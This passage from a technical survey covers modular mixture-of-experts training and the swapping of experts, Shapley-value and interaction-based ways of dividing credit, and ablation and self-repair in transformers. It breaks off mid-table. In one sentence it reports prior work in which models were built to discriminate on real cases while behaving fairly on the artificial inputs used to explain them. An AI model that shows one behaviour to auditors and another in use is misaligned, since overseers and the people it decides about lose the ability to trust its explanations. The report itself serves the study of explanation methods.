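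Shi and colleagues first tested the method with the public model and experts in mathematics, code and educational text. Without any joint training, the average score over eight groups of benchmarks rose from 36.9 for the public model to 46.7. It was 44.4 when they left out the constant and the method's starting values for the router's rows. Of the ingredients they removed, training beside the anchor mattered by far the most. Without it, the average fell to 38.8, little better than the public model, and the mathematics score fell to 19.3, compared with at least 44.9 in the other versions.

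Joint training at the end helped only slightly. Tuning the router on public text that resembled each owner's data raised the average to 47.8. A standard mixture trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much, enough to go through all the data. The 3.7-point gap between 47.8 and 51.5 is a rough estimate of the performance an organisation gives up by keeping its data private.

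With all seven private collections, the average over a wider set of tests rose from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of 24%. The paper's abstract gives a much larger gain of 41%, which cannot be reproduced from its tables of averages. The combined model also lost some of the code expert's skill, scoring 17.2 on code compared with the expert's 21.0, though this was still far above the public model's 1.1.

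### Why routing works better than averaging

When Shi and colleagues instead averaged the weights of separately trained models, the resulting model scored only 39.6 on the four-part test, partly because the separate models had no anchor during training. But averaging also removes the router's control over how much of each expert to use, and Lasby and colleagues worked out how much this hurts performance.

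Suppose two experts output 10 and 0. For one input, the router gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the layer outputs 9. For another input, the weights are 0.1 and 0.9, and the layer outputs 1. A single merged expert that always returns the average outputs 5 both times, so its squared error is 16 in each case. If the two weights always sum to 1 and the gap between the experts is constant, the smallest possible average error is

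variance of the first expert's weight × (gap between the experts)²

which is 0.16 × 100 = 16 here. Merging is therefore harmless when the experts are identical or when the router always mixes them in the same proportions. Otherwise, no fixed mixture can avoid the error. The derivation treats averaging the weights of two experts as if it averaged their outputs, which is only approximately true.

### Separate training for skills and behaviour

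FlexOlmo's recipe works for pre-training, which mostly adds knowledge. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) that it fails in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. With all the shared layers frozen, an expert in tool use scored 20.3 out of 100, while a model with no training in tool use scored 19.6. The frozen layers could not represent the new tokens that mark a tool call. When the team unfroze the layers that convert tokens to and from numbers, the expert's score rose to 46.4. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also made no progress with the shared layers frozen.

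BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route) therefore relaxes the fixed interface in stages. Each expert still trains beside a frozen anchor. The shared layers stay frozen during mid-training, when the expert trains on large amounts of text on its subject. The layers that handle tokens can change during fine-tuning on example answers, and all the shared layers can change during reinforcement learning. The mathematics and code experts go through all three stages, while the tool use and safety experts need only fine-tuning.

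The engineers then put the experts in one model and average any shared layers that have diverged. Finally, they train only the router, using 5% of the fine-tuning data from all four subjects.

The table compares the result with other ways of adding the same four skills to a model with 7 billion weights. The overall score averages seven categories, and the table shows four of them.

| Method | Overall | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety |
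|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 31.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 51.3 |
| Averaged weights, with mid-training | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 9.1 |
| Averaged weights, no mid-training | 36.9 | 42.6 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 78.5 |
| Routing between fully separate models (BTX) | 46.7 | 36.4 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 93.9 |
| Joint retraining, no mid-training | 47.8 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 92.8 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 94.0 |
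| Joint retraining, with mid-training | 50.5 | 43.2 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 90.4 |

BAR scored 1.3 points higher than joint retraining without mid-training, but that comparison favours BAR because its mathematics and code experts had mid-training. BAR came close to full retraining but did not beat it, scoring 1.4 points lower overall and 9.7 lower on code. Full retraining also produced a single network of the original size, whereas BAR runs five experts for each token.

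BAR's main advantage is that updates take less compute. If a developer adds four skills one at a time and retrains on everything each time, the training covers 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 skills' worth of data. With BAR it covers four, though each run takes somewhat more compute because the anchor has to run as well.

BTX trains whole models separately, with no anchor, and then adds a router. It has the best mathematics score in the table but scores 17.8 points below BAR on code. Morrison and colleagues attribute this to greater divergence between the models, which allows each one higher peak performance but makes them harder to combine. Merging by addition involves a similar trade-off.

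The experts also needed some shared training data, so each was fine-tuned on general instructions as well as examples from its own subject. Without the general instructions, the mathematics expert's overall score after fine-tuning fell from 36.8 to 25.8, and its chat score fell from 40.9 to 15.7.

### Smaller experts for a Danish project

FlexOlmo adds a full-sized expert for every contributor, so its memory requirements grow quickly. *Modular LLMs at scale* (Ai2, 2026) describes how this became an obstacle for Danish Foundation Models, which develops open language models for Danish. Ai2, a research institute, developed FlexOlmo, EMO and BAR but had no part in the Danish work. Danish hospitals, universities and companies often hold text that they can't share, and many of them have only modest computers.

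In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) shrank the experts. They subtracted the anchor's weights from each expert's, much as one calculates a task vector, and kept only the strongest directions of the difference, which lowered its rank. With four active experts, a mixture of seven full-sized experts had 33.3 billion weights and averaged 45.5 on six groups of benchmarks. The best compressed version had 10.75 billion weights and averaged 47.2.

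Discarding most of what the experts learned improved the result, probably because the compressed experts stay closer to the anchor and so interfere less with one another. Interference did hurt the full-sized experts, whose average fell from 45.5 to 41.3 when all seven were active instead of four. Pirchert and colleagues also found that an expert that scored well on its own did not necessarily contribute much to the mixture.

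However, the tests covered general knowledge and reasoning but not news writing or programming, so they did not test two of the experts on the tasks they were built for. The best mixture reduced the news expert to rank 1, cutting its size by 99.96%, so the reduced expert must have been almost identical to the public model on these benchmarks. Reasoning tasks needed much higher ranks than knowledge tasks, and the mathematics expert got slightly worse even at the highest rank that saved memory. The experiment also reused FlexOlmo's published experts, so it shows that smaller experts can work together but does not yet test experts trained on private Danish text.

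### Removing or replacing an expert

The best evidence that an expert can be replaced comes from BAR. Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, then retrained the router. The combined model's code score rose by 16.5 points, and no other category changed by more than 1.9. On its own, the new expert was 20.7 points better than the old one, so the combined model gained about 80% of the improvement. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the combined model's mathematics score by 13.0 points, compared with 13.9 for the expert on its own.

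Removal also worked in FlexOlmo. When Shi and colleagues deleted the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. Since no other expert had trained on the news collection, deleting that expert also removed the influence of its data, which is hard to do in a jointly trained model. But some of an expert's data may leak while the expert is in the model. Of the mathematics documents they tested, the researchers could extract 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had never seen them.

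EMO's experts were easier to remove from the full model than to reinsert. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a group of 32 experts and returned them to the full model, which improved, but by less than the group had on its own.

Adding experts can also change other skills unintentionally. Adding the four experts lowered BAR's chat score from 48.9 to 38.7, even though the anchor's weights were frozen. The two-expert models already showed most of this loss, scoring between 38.1 and 42.5. Full retraining also lowered the chat score, to 43.2, so only part of the loss is specific to BAR. Adding the mathematics expert alone, however, raised the safety score from 51.3 to 69.5, perhaps because its training data included general instructions.

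BAR's router, too, depends on which experts are running. A model with only the anchor and the mathematics expert scored 57.9 on mathematics. The five-expert model scored 56.2 with all five experts running per token and 55.1 with four, but 23.4 with two, about the same as the initial model. Changing the number of experts running did not change the mathematics expert or the shared layers, so the loss must come from how the router chose and weighted the experts. The five-expert model therefore needs most of its experts running to do well at mathematics, which removes much of the usual saving in computation.

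In models whose experts train together, a few experts can be indispensable for reasons unrelated to any subject. Su, Li and colleagues removed three such experts from the 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B (*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, 2025). The model's average score fell from 70.2 to 55.0, and its GSM8K score from 89.6 to 42.4. Removing three random experts made almost no difference. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten of the indispensable experts reduced the average from 75.6 to 1.8.

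These experts sit in early layers and produce extremely large values, which pass through the hidden state to nearly all later layers. The attention layers rely on those values to form attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. Su and colleagues found the same few experts whatever text they used, so a developer who chose which experts to delete based on subject could easily remove one of these by mistake.

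FlexOlmo and BAR avoid some of this risk because they keep the original feedforward network as the anchor and add every new expert to a model that already works. The experts still depend on the anchor. In BAR, developers can replace the code expert without retraining the others, but if they upgrade the anchor, they have to retrain every expert that was trained to work with it.

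## How can credit be divided when the parts interact?

As the lung cancer example showed, the separately measured effects of interacting parts don't add up to the total gain, so dividing the credit requires a rule.

Suppose a system scores 20 points without improvements A and B, 30 with A alone, 25 with B alone and 60 with both. The gain to divide is 40 points, and the interaction is 60 − 30 − 25 + 20, or 25 points. We could credit each part with what it adds to the baseline, or with what the full system loses without it (leave-one-out credit). The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages a part's effect over every order of adding the parts.

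| Rule | Credit to A | Credit to B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each part to the baseline | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Remove each part from the full system | 35 | 30 | 65 |
| Shapley value | 22.5 | 17.5 | 40 |

Only the Shapley value divides exactly the 40 points that the team gained.

### The Shapley value

If the team adds A first, A raises the score by 10 and B then raises it by 30. If the team adds B first, B raises the score by 5 and A then raises it by 35. The average over the two orders is 22.5 for A and 17.5 for B, so each part gets credit for the gain it produces alone plus half of the interaction.

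The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced the rule in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the score with only the parts in S, and s is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the proportion of the n! possible orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. An exact calculation needs the score of every combination, which means four tests for two parts but 1,024 for ten. Researchers with many parts usually sample some of the orders instead.

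The main argument for the rule is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) states them for scores from which the baseline has already been subtracted:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total gain.
- Symmetry: two parts that add the same amount to every set of other parts get equal shares.
- Null player: a part that never adds anything gets nothing.
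- Linearity: if a measure is a weighted sum of two other measures, each part's share is the same weighted sum of its shares on those two.

These axioms determine the answer for A and B. Linearity lets us treat the gain as three separate amounts: 10 points that need only A, 5 that need only B, and 25 that need both. B is a null player for the 10 points, so A gets all of them, and B gets the 5 for the same reason. A and B are symmetric for the remaining 25, so each gets 12.5.

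Linearity is convenient when a score averages several benchmarks, because each part's share of the average gain is then the average of its shares on the individual benchmarks. But it is the hardest axiom to defend as fair. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that gives null players nothing and divides the whole gain equally among the other players. This rule satisfies the other three axioms and would give A and B 20 points each.

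### What the shares leave out

Shapley values always sum to the total gain, but very different systems can have the same values. In each system below, A gets 22.5 points and B gets 17.5.

| System | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Loss if A is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B help each other | 20 | 30 | 25 | 60 | 35 |
| A and B are additive | 20 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 60 | 22.5 |
| A and B overlap | 20 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 10 |

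A team that knows only the shares cannot tell whether removing A would lower the score by 10 points or 35. A part can also have a share of zero and still affect the score. If A adds 10 points alone but subtracts 10 when B is present, its Shapley value is zero.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three organisations that supply training data. In one case, each organisation holds a different third of what the model needs. In another, two of them hold the same two thirds and the other holds the rest. Every organisation's Shapley value is one third in both cases. But in the second case, removing one of the two organisations with identical data doesn't affect performance, while removing the organisation with different data lowers it by a third.

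They also prove that, without assumptions about how the parts combine, no test based only on Shapley values can reliably beat random guessing at telling which of two sets is better. This is a worst-case result. If the data consist of good and bad examples, and replacing a bad example with a good one never hurts, choosing the examples with the highest Shapley values is optimal. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) similarly proves that systems with identical Shapley values can have different best orders for adding parts.

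### Reporting the interaction separately

An interaction index gives joint effects their own scores instead of dividing them among the parts. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) proposes one whose scores still sum to the total gain. In our example, it assigns 10 points to A, 5 to B and 25 to the pair.

When more than two parts interact, the indices assign credit differently. Suppose each of three parts adds 1 point alone, and all three together add another 12, for a total gain of 15. If we report credit only for single parts and pairs, the Shapley–Taylor index assigns 1 point to each part and 4 to each pair. The older Shapley interaction index assigns 6 to each pair. The pair credits then sum to 18, so each part needs a credit of −1 to bring the total back to 15, even though every part helps.

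The Shapley–Taylor result is easier to interpret, but its pair entries are also misleading, because no pair produces any extra gain without the third part. Reporting the three-way interaction separately solves this but makes the list longer, since ten parts have 120 groups of three in addition to 45 pairs.

Fried (2026), in *What Semivalues Cannot See*, calculated how much information the shorter summaries lose. Semivalues are rules that average a part's effect over sets of other parts, with weights that depend only on the size of the set. They include the Shapley value, leave-one-out credit and credit for adding a part to the baseline. The shares under every semivalue are enough to reconstruct all the scores when there are two or three parts, but not when there are four or more. For ten parts, all semivalues together provide 91 independent numbers, while a full description needs 1,023.

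Fried's simplest example has four parts. A and B together gain an extra point, as do C and D. A and C together lose a point, as do B and D. Every part is in one good pair and one bad pair, so the effects cancel in its share under every semivalue. An engineer with room for only two parts could not tell from the shares which pairs to avoid.

This matters more often in some systems than in others. Fried measured how much of the pattern of scores the whole family can capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was mostly between 0.90 and 1.00 for standard economic problems, such as sharing the cost of an airport runway, but averaged 0.089 for systems with random scores for every combination. Fried expects uses in machine learning to be closer to the random systems but did not test any. Few real systems are likely to be that irregular, since similar combinations usually have related scores.

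### Redundant and jointly necessary parts

The rules disagree most when parts are completely redundant or dependent on each other. Suppose the baseline is again 20 and the full system scores 60. Either part alone scores 60 if A and B are redundant, but only 20 if both are needed for any gain.

| Relationship | Credit for adding each part to the baseline | Leave-one-out credit for each | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
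|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 40 | 0 | 20 | −40 |
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 40 | 20 | +40 |

An ablation study that removed one part at a time would find that neither part of the redundant system matters, although removing both would lose the whole gain. In the jointly necessary system, it would attribute the whole gain to each part. The Shapley values are the same for both systems.

In many systems, some parts are needed together while others can substitute for each other. Kumar and colleagues discuss a beetle whose wings grow longer than normal if it lives at certain temperatures and has either of two mutations. If the beetle has both mutations, removing one leaves its wings long, but changing the temperature restores normal wings, so leave-one-out gives all the credit to the temperature. The Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds and each mutation one sixth. Kumar and colleagues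 argue that people would name just the temperature as the cause, because it is the only necessary one.

Shapley shares also depend on what we count as one part. Suppose we add C, an exact copy of B, to our original example. The system still scores 60, but A's share rises from 22.5 to 26.7, and B and C together get only 13.3, less than B's original 17.5. If we instead split B into two halves that are useless without each other, A's share falls to 18.3 and the halves together get 21.7. A search tool and its index can therefore get more total credit when a report lists them as two components than when it lists them as one, even if the system is identical.

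### Why a share of variance is not a share of causation

Another way to divide credit is variance decomposition, or analysis of variance, which compares many systems and measures how much of the variation in their scores is associated with each part. Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean.

Suppose half of the systems have A and half have B, independently, so the scores 20, 30, 25 and 60 are equally common. Their mean is 33.75 and their variance is 242. Systems with A score 22.5 points higher on average than systems without it. If a fraction p of the systems have A, that difference contributes p(1 − p) × 22.5² to the variance, which is 127 when p is one half. The same calculation for B gives 77, and the remaining 39 comes from the interaction.

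The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of systems. The effect of A on a given system is the same throughout.

| Systems in the sample | Share for A | Share for B | Share for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% have A, 50% have B | 52% | 32% | 16% |
| 50% have A, 90% have B | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| 90% have A, 50% have B | 18% | 76% | 6% |

When 90% of the systems have B, B's share falls because few systems lack it. A's share rises, partly because adding A to a system usually gains 35 points rather than 10.

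These figures illustrate Lewontin's objection that a share of variance depends on the population sampled. In genetics, a trait can have a heritability of 1, meaning that genetic differences account for all its variation, yet a simple change in the environment can still alter it completely.

Lewontin also pointed out that removing a source of variation can increase the total variation. In our example, giving B to every system leaves only the scores 25 and 60, and the variance rises from 242 to 306. So we cannot infer from B's share of the variance how much variation would disappear if all the systems had B.

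An interaction can account for little of the variance even when the parts are far from additive. Here the interaction contributes 25 of the 40 points gained but accounts for only 16% of the variance in the first sample and 5% in the second. Lewontin made the same objection to researchers who justified additive models by finding little interaction within a narrow range of environments.

Lewontin recommended studying the norm of reaction, which lists the outcome for every combination of genotype and environment. In data on fruit flies raised at three temperatures, the genotype that survived best at one temperature did not always survive best at another. The equivalent for A and B is the list of four scores.

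If the parts are additive, each has the same effect in every sample, and Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance can then recover those effects. The shares of variance still depend on how common each part is. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that the method is a poor way to measure how strong a cause is, even across a population.

### Disputes over Shapley-based explanations

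The best-developed criticism of Shapley values concerns their use in explaining a model's individual predictions. Here the parts are the model's inputs, or features, such as a loan applicant's income and age. Their shares usually sum to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output.

The difficulty is defining v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so researchers fill it in. The conditional method averages the output over people who match the applicant on the known features. The interventional method keeps the applicant's known features and fills in the rest from other people, even if the combination is unrealistic.

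Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this choice undermines the claim that the Shapley value is unique. The axioms select one rule only after someone has chosen v, and different choices give very different results. In one of their examples, a model squares feature y and ignores feature x. In nearly all the data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, but one rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The model's output for that case is 25, 22.5 above the average. The conditional method gives x half of the difference because knowing that x is 5 identifies the case. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses x.

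The interventional method gives x no credit, but it has to test the model on unrealistic inputs. If one feature is always the product of two others, replacing it alone creates cases that could never occur, so the model was not trained on them. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminated on real cases but behaved fairly on the artificial cases used to explain them.

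Sundararajan and Najmi propose a version called Baseline Shapley, which replaces missing features with those of one chosen reference case. They prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of axioms about the model itself. A slightly different list leads to integrated gradients, which raises all the features together in small steps instead of switching them on one at a time. For a model that adds two features and cubes the result, with values of 5 and 1 and a reference case of zeros, Baseline Shapley gives credits of 170 and 46, while integrated gradients gives 180 and 36. The credits also depend on the reference case. For example, an applicant who wants to know what to change needs a reference case of the same age, because age can't be changed.

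Defenders of Shapley values disagree about which value function v to use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the interventional method is correct because dropping a feature is a causal intervention on the model. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to both groups of critics in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional method for someone who wants to know how a bank's model works, and the conditional method for a biologist looking for genes that affect a disease.

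Chen and colleagues tested this on both kinds of problem. In the loan test, they set applicants' features to the average one by one, starting with the features each method ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This was almost guaranteed, because in their linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is the amount the prediction falls when that feature is set to its average. The gene test is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did.

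Their reply addresses the objection that there are two methods, but not Kumar and colleagues' point that a Shapley value is a poor guide to action. Suppose a model's output is 2 − (x − 1)² and averages zero. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, and x has a Shapley value of 2. Any change to x would lower the score, but the positive Shapley value might lead the person to think that raising x would help.

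Later critics have focused on v, the function that assigns a value to each combination of parts. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that features irrelevant to a prediction can receive credit while relevant ones receive none. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes such flaws solely to the choice of v, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out properties that a corrected v should have. A team that can build and test every version of its system avoids much of this dispute because it can measure v directly. It still has to decide whether removing a component means leaving its place empty or putting back the component it replaced.

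### Matching the rule to the question

The Shapley value's main strength is that its shares sum to the total, as they must when a fixed payment is divided among contributors. The contributors still have to agree on v. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), which examines how to pay publishers whose work contributes to AI answers, proves that dividing the money equally and paying whichever publisher broke the news are both Shapley values, for different definitions of v. Contributors can also profit by registering as several people, as when we split B into halves. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment rule can give every registered name its exact Shapley value and also always prevent this, so a payment scheme needs some way to establish who the contributors are.

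To decide whether to remove a part, a team should use its leave-one-out credit. Suppose running A costs as much as the team would pay for 30 points. The team should keep A because the system would lose 35 points without it, even though A's Shapley value of only 22.5 suggests dropping it. To decide whether to remove two parts, the team has to test the system without both, since each might compensate for the loss of the other. If the team has neither part and can afford only one, it should compare what each adds to the baseline.

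Predicting a new combination requires the interactions. Suppose the team develops a third part, C, and measures 28 points with C alone, 40 with A and C, and 35 with B and C. If there is no extra three-way interaction, the score with all three should be the sum of the pairs' scores, minus the sum of the single parts' scores, plus the baseline:

(60 + 40 + 35) − (30 + 25 + 28) + 20 = 72

For ten parts, this approach needs 56 tests instead of 1,024. *Faith-Shap* (2022) takes a related approach, choosing the interaction terms that best approximate the scores of all the combinations. Either forecast can fail if larger groups of parts interact strongly, so the team should test a few larger combinations before relying on it.

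## Can a model's output be credited to its components or its training examples?

The systems in the previous section had only two or three parts, so researchers could test every combination. A language model has hundreds of attention heads and far more neurons, so they can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Transformers seem to offer a shortcut, because their components build the output by addition.

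### The residual stream

For each token in a text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. The stream starts as a representation of the token. Each attention head and feedforward layer then uses the current stream to calculate another list of the same length, and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, the stream is therefore the initial representation plus everything the components added.

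To predict the next token, the model divides the final stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called normalisation. It then multiplies the result by a table with one column for each possible token, which gives every token a logit, or raw score. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the logits as a sum over layers. Leaving out a fixed adjustment to each entry, the formula is

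logit of a token = (1/σ) × sum over components of (component's output · token's column)

where σ is the size of the final stream. As long as σ stays fixed, the logit is exactly a sum with one term per component. Each term is that component's direct effect. A head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the token "Paris", for example, supplies 0.5 of that token's logit.

These terms always add up to the total, but they do not predict the effect of removing a component. One reason is that later components respond to what earlier ones added. Suppose an early head adds x to a token's score, and a later layer subtracts whatever that head added. The head's direct effect is x, but removing the head does not change the score, because the later layer then has nothing to subtract.

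The other reason is normalisation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, consider a head in the last layer with no other component after it. If S is the size of the stream before the head is ablated and S′ is the size afterwards, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the head contributes 0.5 to it. If ablating the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31, rather than by −0.5. If S/S′ is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, even though the head's own contribution was positive. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they replaced a head's output with zeros.

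### Direct and total effects

A component's direct effect is the change in the output when its contribution changes and every other component keeps its original value. The total effect also includes the responses of later components. Early layers can have large total effects and almost no direct effect, because they mainly produce information that later layers use. Of the two, only direct effects are guaranteed to sum to the logit.

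To measure a component's total effect by ablation, researchers have to choose a replacement for its output. Zero ablation uses zeros, and mean ablation uses the component's average output over many texts. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. This output is realistic, but the result depends on which text the researchers pick, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative texts for each prompt.

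The choice of replacement also affects normalisation. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head of the small model Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. The residual stream shrank on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled one, 99% when they used the mean and 100% when they used zeros.

### Self-repair

McGrath and colleagues measured the effects of removing a layer from a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also break the layers that depend on it.

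Later layers offset much of the damage. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the score of the model's preferred answer more than before. Many late feedforward layers normally lowered that score, and they lowered it less once an attention layer had stopped raising it. In the middle of the network, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit. The researchers named the increased contribution from other attention layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

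An earlier study had found backup heads in GPT-2 Small and suggested that dropout caused them, since a network trained with random neurons switched off might learn to work with parts missing. But the model in McGrath and colleagues' study was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several model families, and ordinary text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

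Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was usually partial and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head. Normalisation accounted for perhaps 30% of the self-repair, and small sets of neurons that differed between prompts accounted for some of the rest. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

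Because of self-repair, a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a component is unimportant in the intact model. Leave-one-out credit has the same problem with redundant parts, but in self-repair, a later component that partly opposes an earlier one is enough to cause the problem, even if the two are not duplicates.

### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that self-repair has a single explanation. In this account, the components that seem to step in after an ablation were already responding to the ablated component, and ablation only changes the strength of the signal they respond to.

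In one study, researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement was paired with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The researchers looked for core neurons, which support the right answer on both kinds of statement, and changed these neurons' values by measured amounts.

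Suppose a core neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false twin. The midpoint m is 4. If Δ is the neuron's value on the twin minus its value on the current statement, then setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it would have on the twin.

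| Neuron set to | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +1 | −1 |
| 4 (the midpoint) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | +2 |

In this example, zero ablation pushes the neuron well past its "false" value on the true statement and doubles its normal signal on the false statement, so it does not remove the signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near zero on average, but the dose can be large for pairs of statements on which the neuron's values hardly differ. With resample ablation, the dose depends on the text that supplies the replacement. Each of these methods therefore gives a different, unmeasured dose to each statement.

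The researchers then measured how later components responded. Using only the models' weights, they picked out neurons and other directions whose output promotes or suppresses words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". They defined the contribution E of such a direction as the part of the model's lead for the right answer that disappears when the direction takes the value it would have on the twin. Their proposed law is

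E(λ) = own + γλ

where "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the core neurons, and γ is the strength of the coupling to them. If γ is negative, the direction is a counterweight, which works against the core. If γ is positive, it is a relay, which passes the core's signal on.

Suppose own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5. In the intact model λ is 1, so the direction contributes −0.3 and opposes the right answer. It contributes +0.2 when λ is 0 and +0.7 when λ is −1. Someone who compared only the model before and after an ablation might conclude that the direction had switched on to repair the damage, although neither own nor γ had changed. One neuron in Gemma behaved much like this, contributing −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 when the core neurons took their values from the twin.

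Of the 81 downstream directions that the core could affect, 68 followed the law by the researchers' criterion, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. The criterion was a slope reliably different from zero, which shows that a direction responds to the core but not that the response is a straight line. Predicting contributions at new doses is a better test of the line. The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at +½ and −½. The median error was at most 9% of a direction's range of response, and the lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Since the new doses lie between the fitted ones, another smooth curve might have predicted the contributions equally well.

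The weights also partly predicted which directions would respond most. The more closely a direction's input weights matched the core neuron's output, the larger the magnitude of γ tended to be (rank correlation 0.73), though the match did not predict its sign.

The core was only one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Giving these neurons their values from the twin reduced the model's lead for the right answer by 53% to 57%, but this percentage depends on the baseline. At a dose of −1, the core neurons push the model toward the wrong answer, so the reduction includes both this push and the loss of their support for the right answer. If the lead changes roughly in proportion to the dose, as it did in Llama over larger doses, neutralising the core at a dose of 0 would reduce the lead by only about half as much.

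Anyone who knows γ and the dose can use the law to predict how far a counterweight will shift, but the law does not make credit additive. In the example above, the direction contributes −0.3 when the core has its normal signal and +0.2 when the signal is gone. The difference, −0.5, is γ, which is also the interaction between the direction and the core. Each response is linear in the dose, but its slope is this interaction, which would have to be zero for the two parts' effects to add.

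Ahmad and colleagues found another interaction when they changed two core neurons at once. They report that at low doses the joint effect on the counterweights was larger than the sum of the separate effects. Their figures support this for Mistral but not for Gemma. At the lowest dose in Gemma, changing both neurons produced an average shift of 0.43, less than the 0.47 sum of the shifts from changing each one alone (0.34 and 0.13).

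In GPT-2 Small, where researchers first described backup heads, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues did not repeat McGrath and colleagues' experiments, so it is still unknown whether the attention layer that took over in those experiments was also a counterweight. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation, much less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, although the two studies used different tasks and interventions.

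The evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, on statements the models already judged correctly. The researchers also selected directions with an obvious connection to truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ for other components. They say the law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, because responses level off beyond that range. Some ordinary ablations, such as the zero ablation in the table, fall outside it. It is not known whether the law also holds when models write longer texts.

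### Predicting an output from the components left in place

Even when components interact, a simple sum may predict the model's behaviour well enough to be useful. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested this with a method called COAR. They ablated random sets of components many thousands of times, recorded the output each time, and fitted the equation

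predicted output = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

where zᵢ is 1 if component i is intact and 0 if it is ablated. The weights wᵢ and the constant b are the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. Each weight then serves as the credit for one component. An equation of this kind, which stands in for a more complicated system, is called a linear surrogate.

The system with improvements A and B from the previous section shows how such a surrogate handles an interaction. If all four versions count equally, the best weights are 22.5 for A and 17.5 for B, with a constant of 13.75.

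| Version | Actual score | Surrogate | Leave-one-out credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 13.75 | −5 |
| A only | 30 | 36.25 | 30 |
| B only | 25 | 31.25 | 25 |
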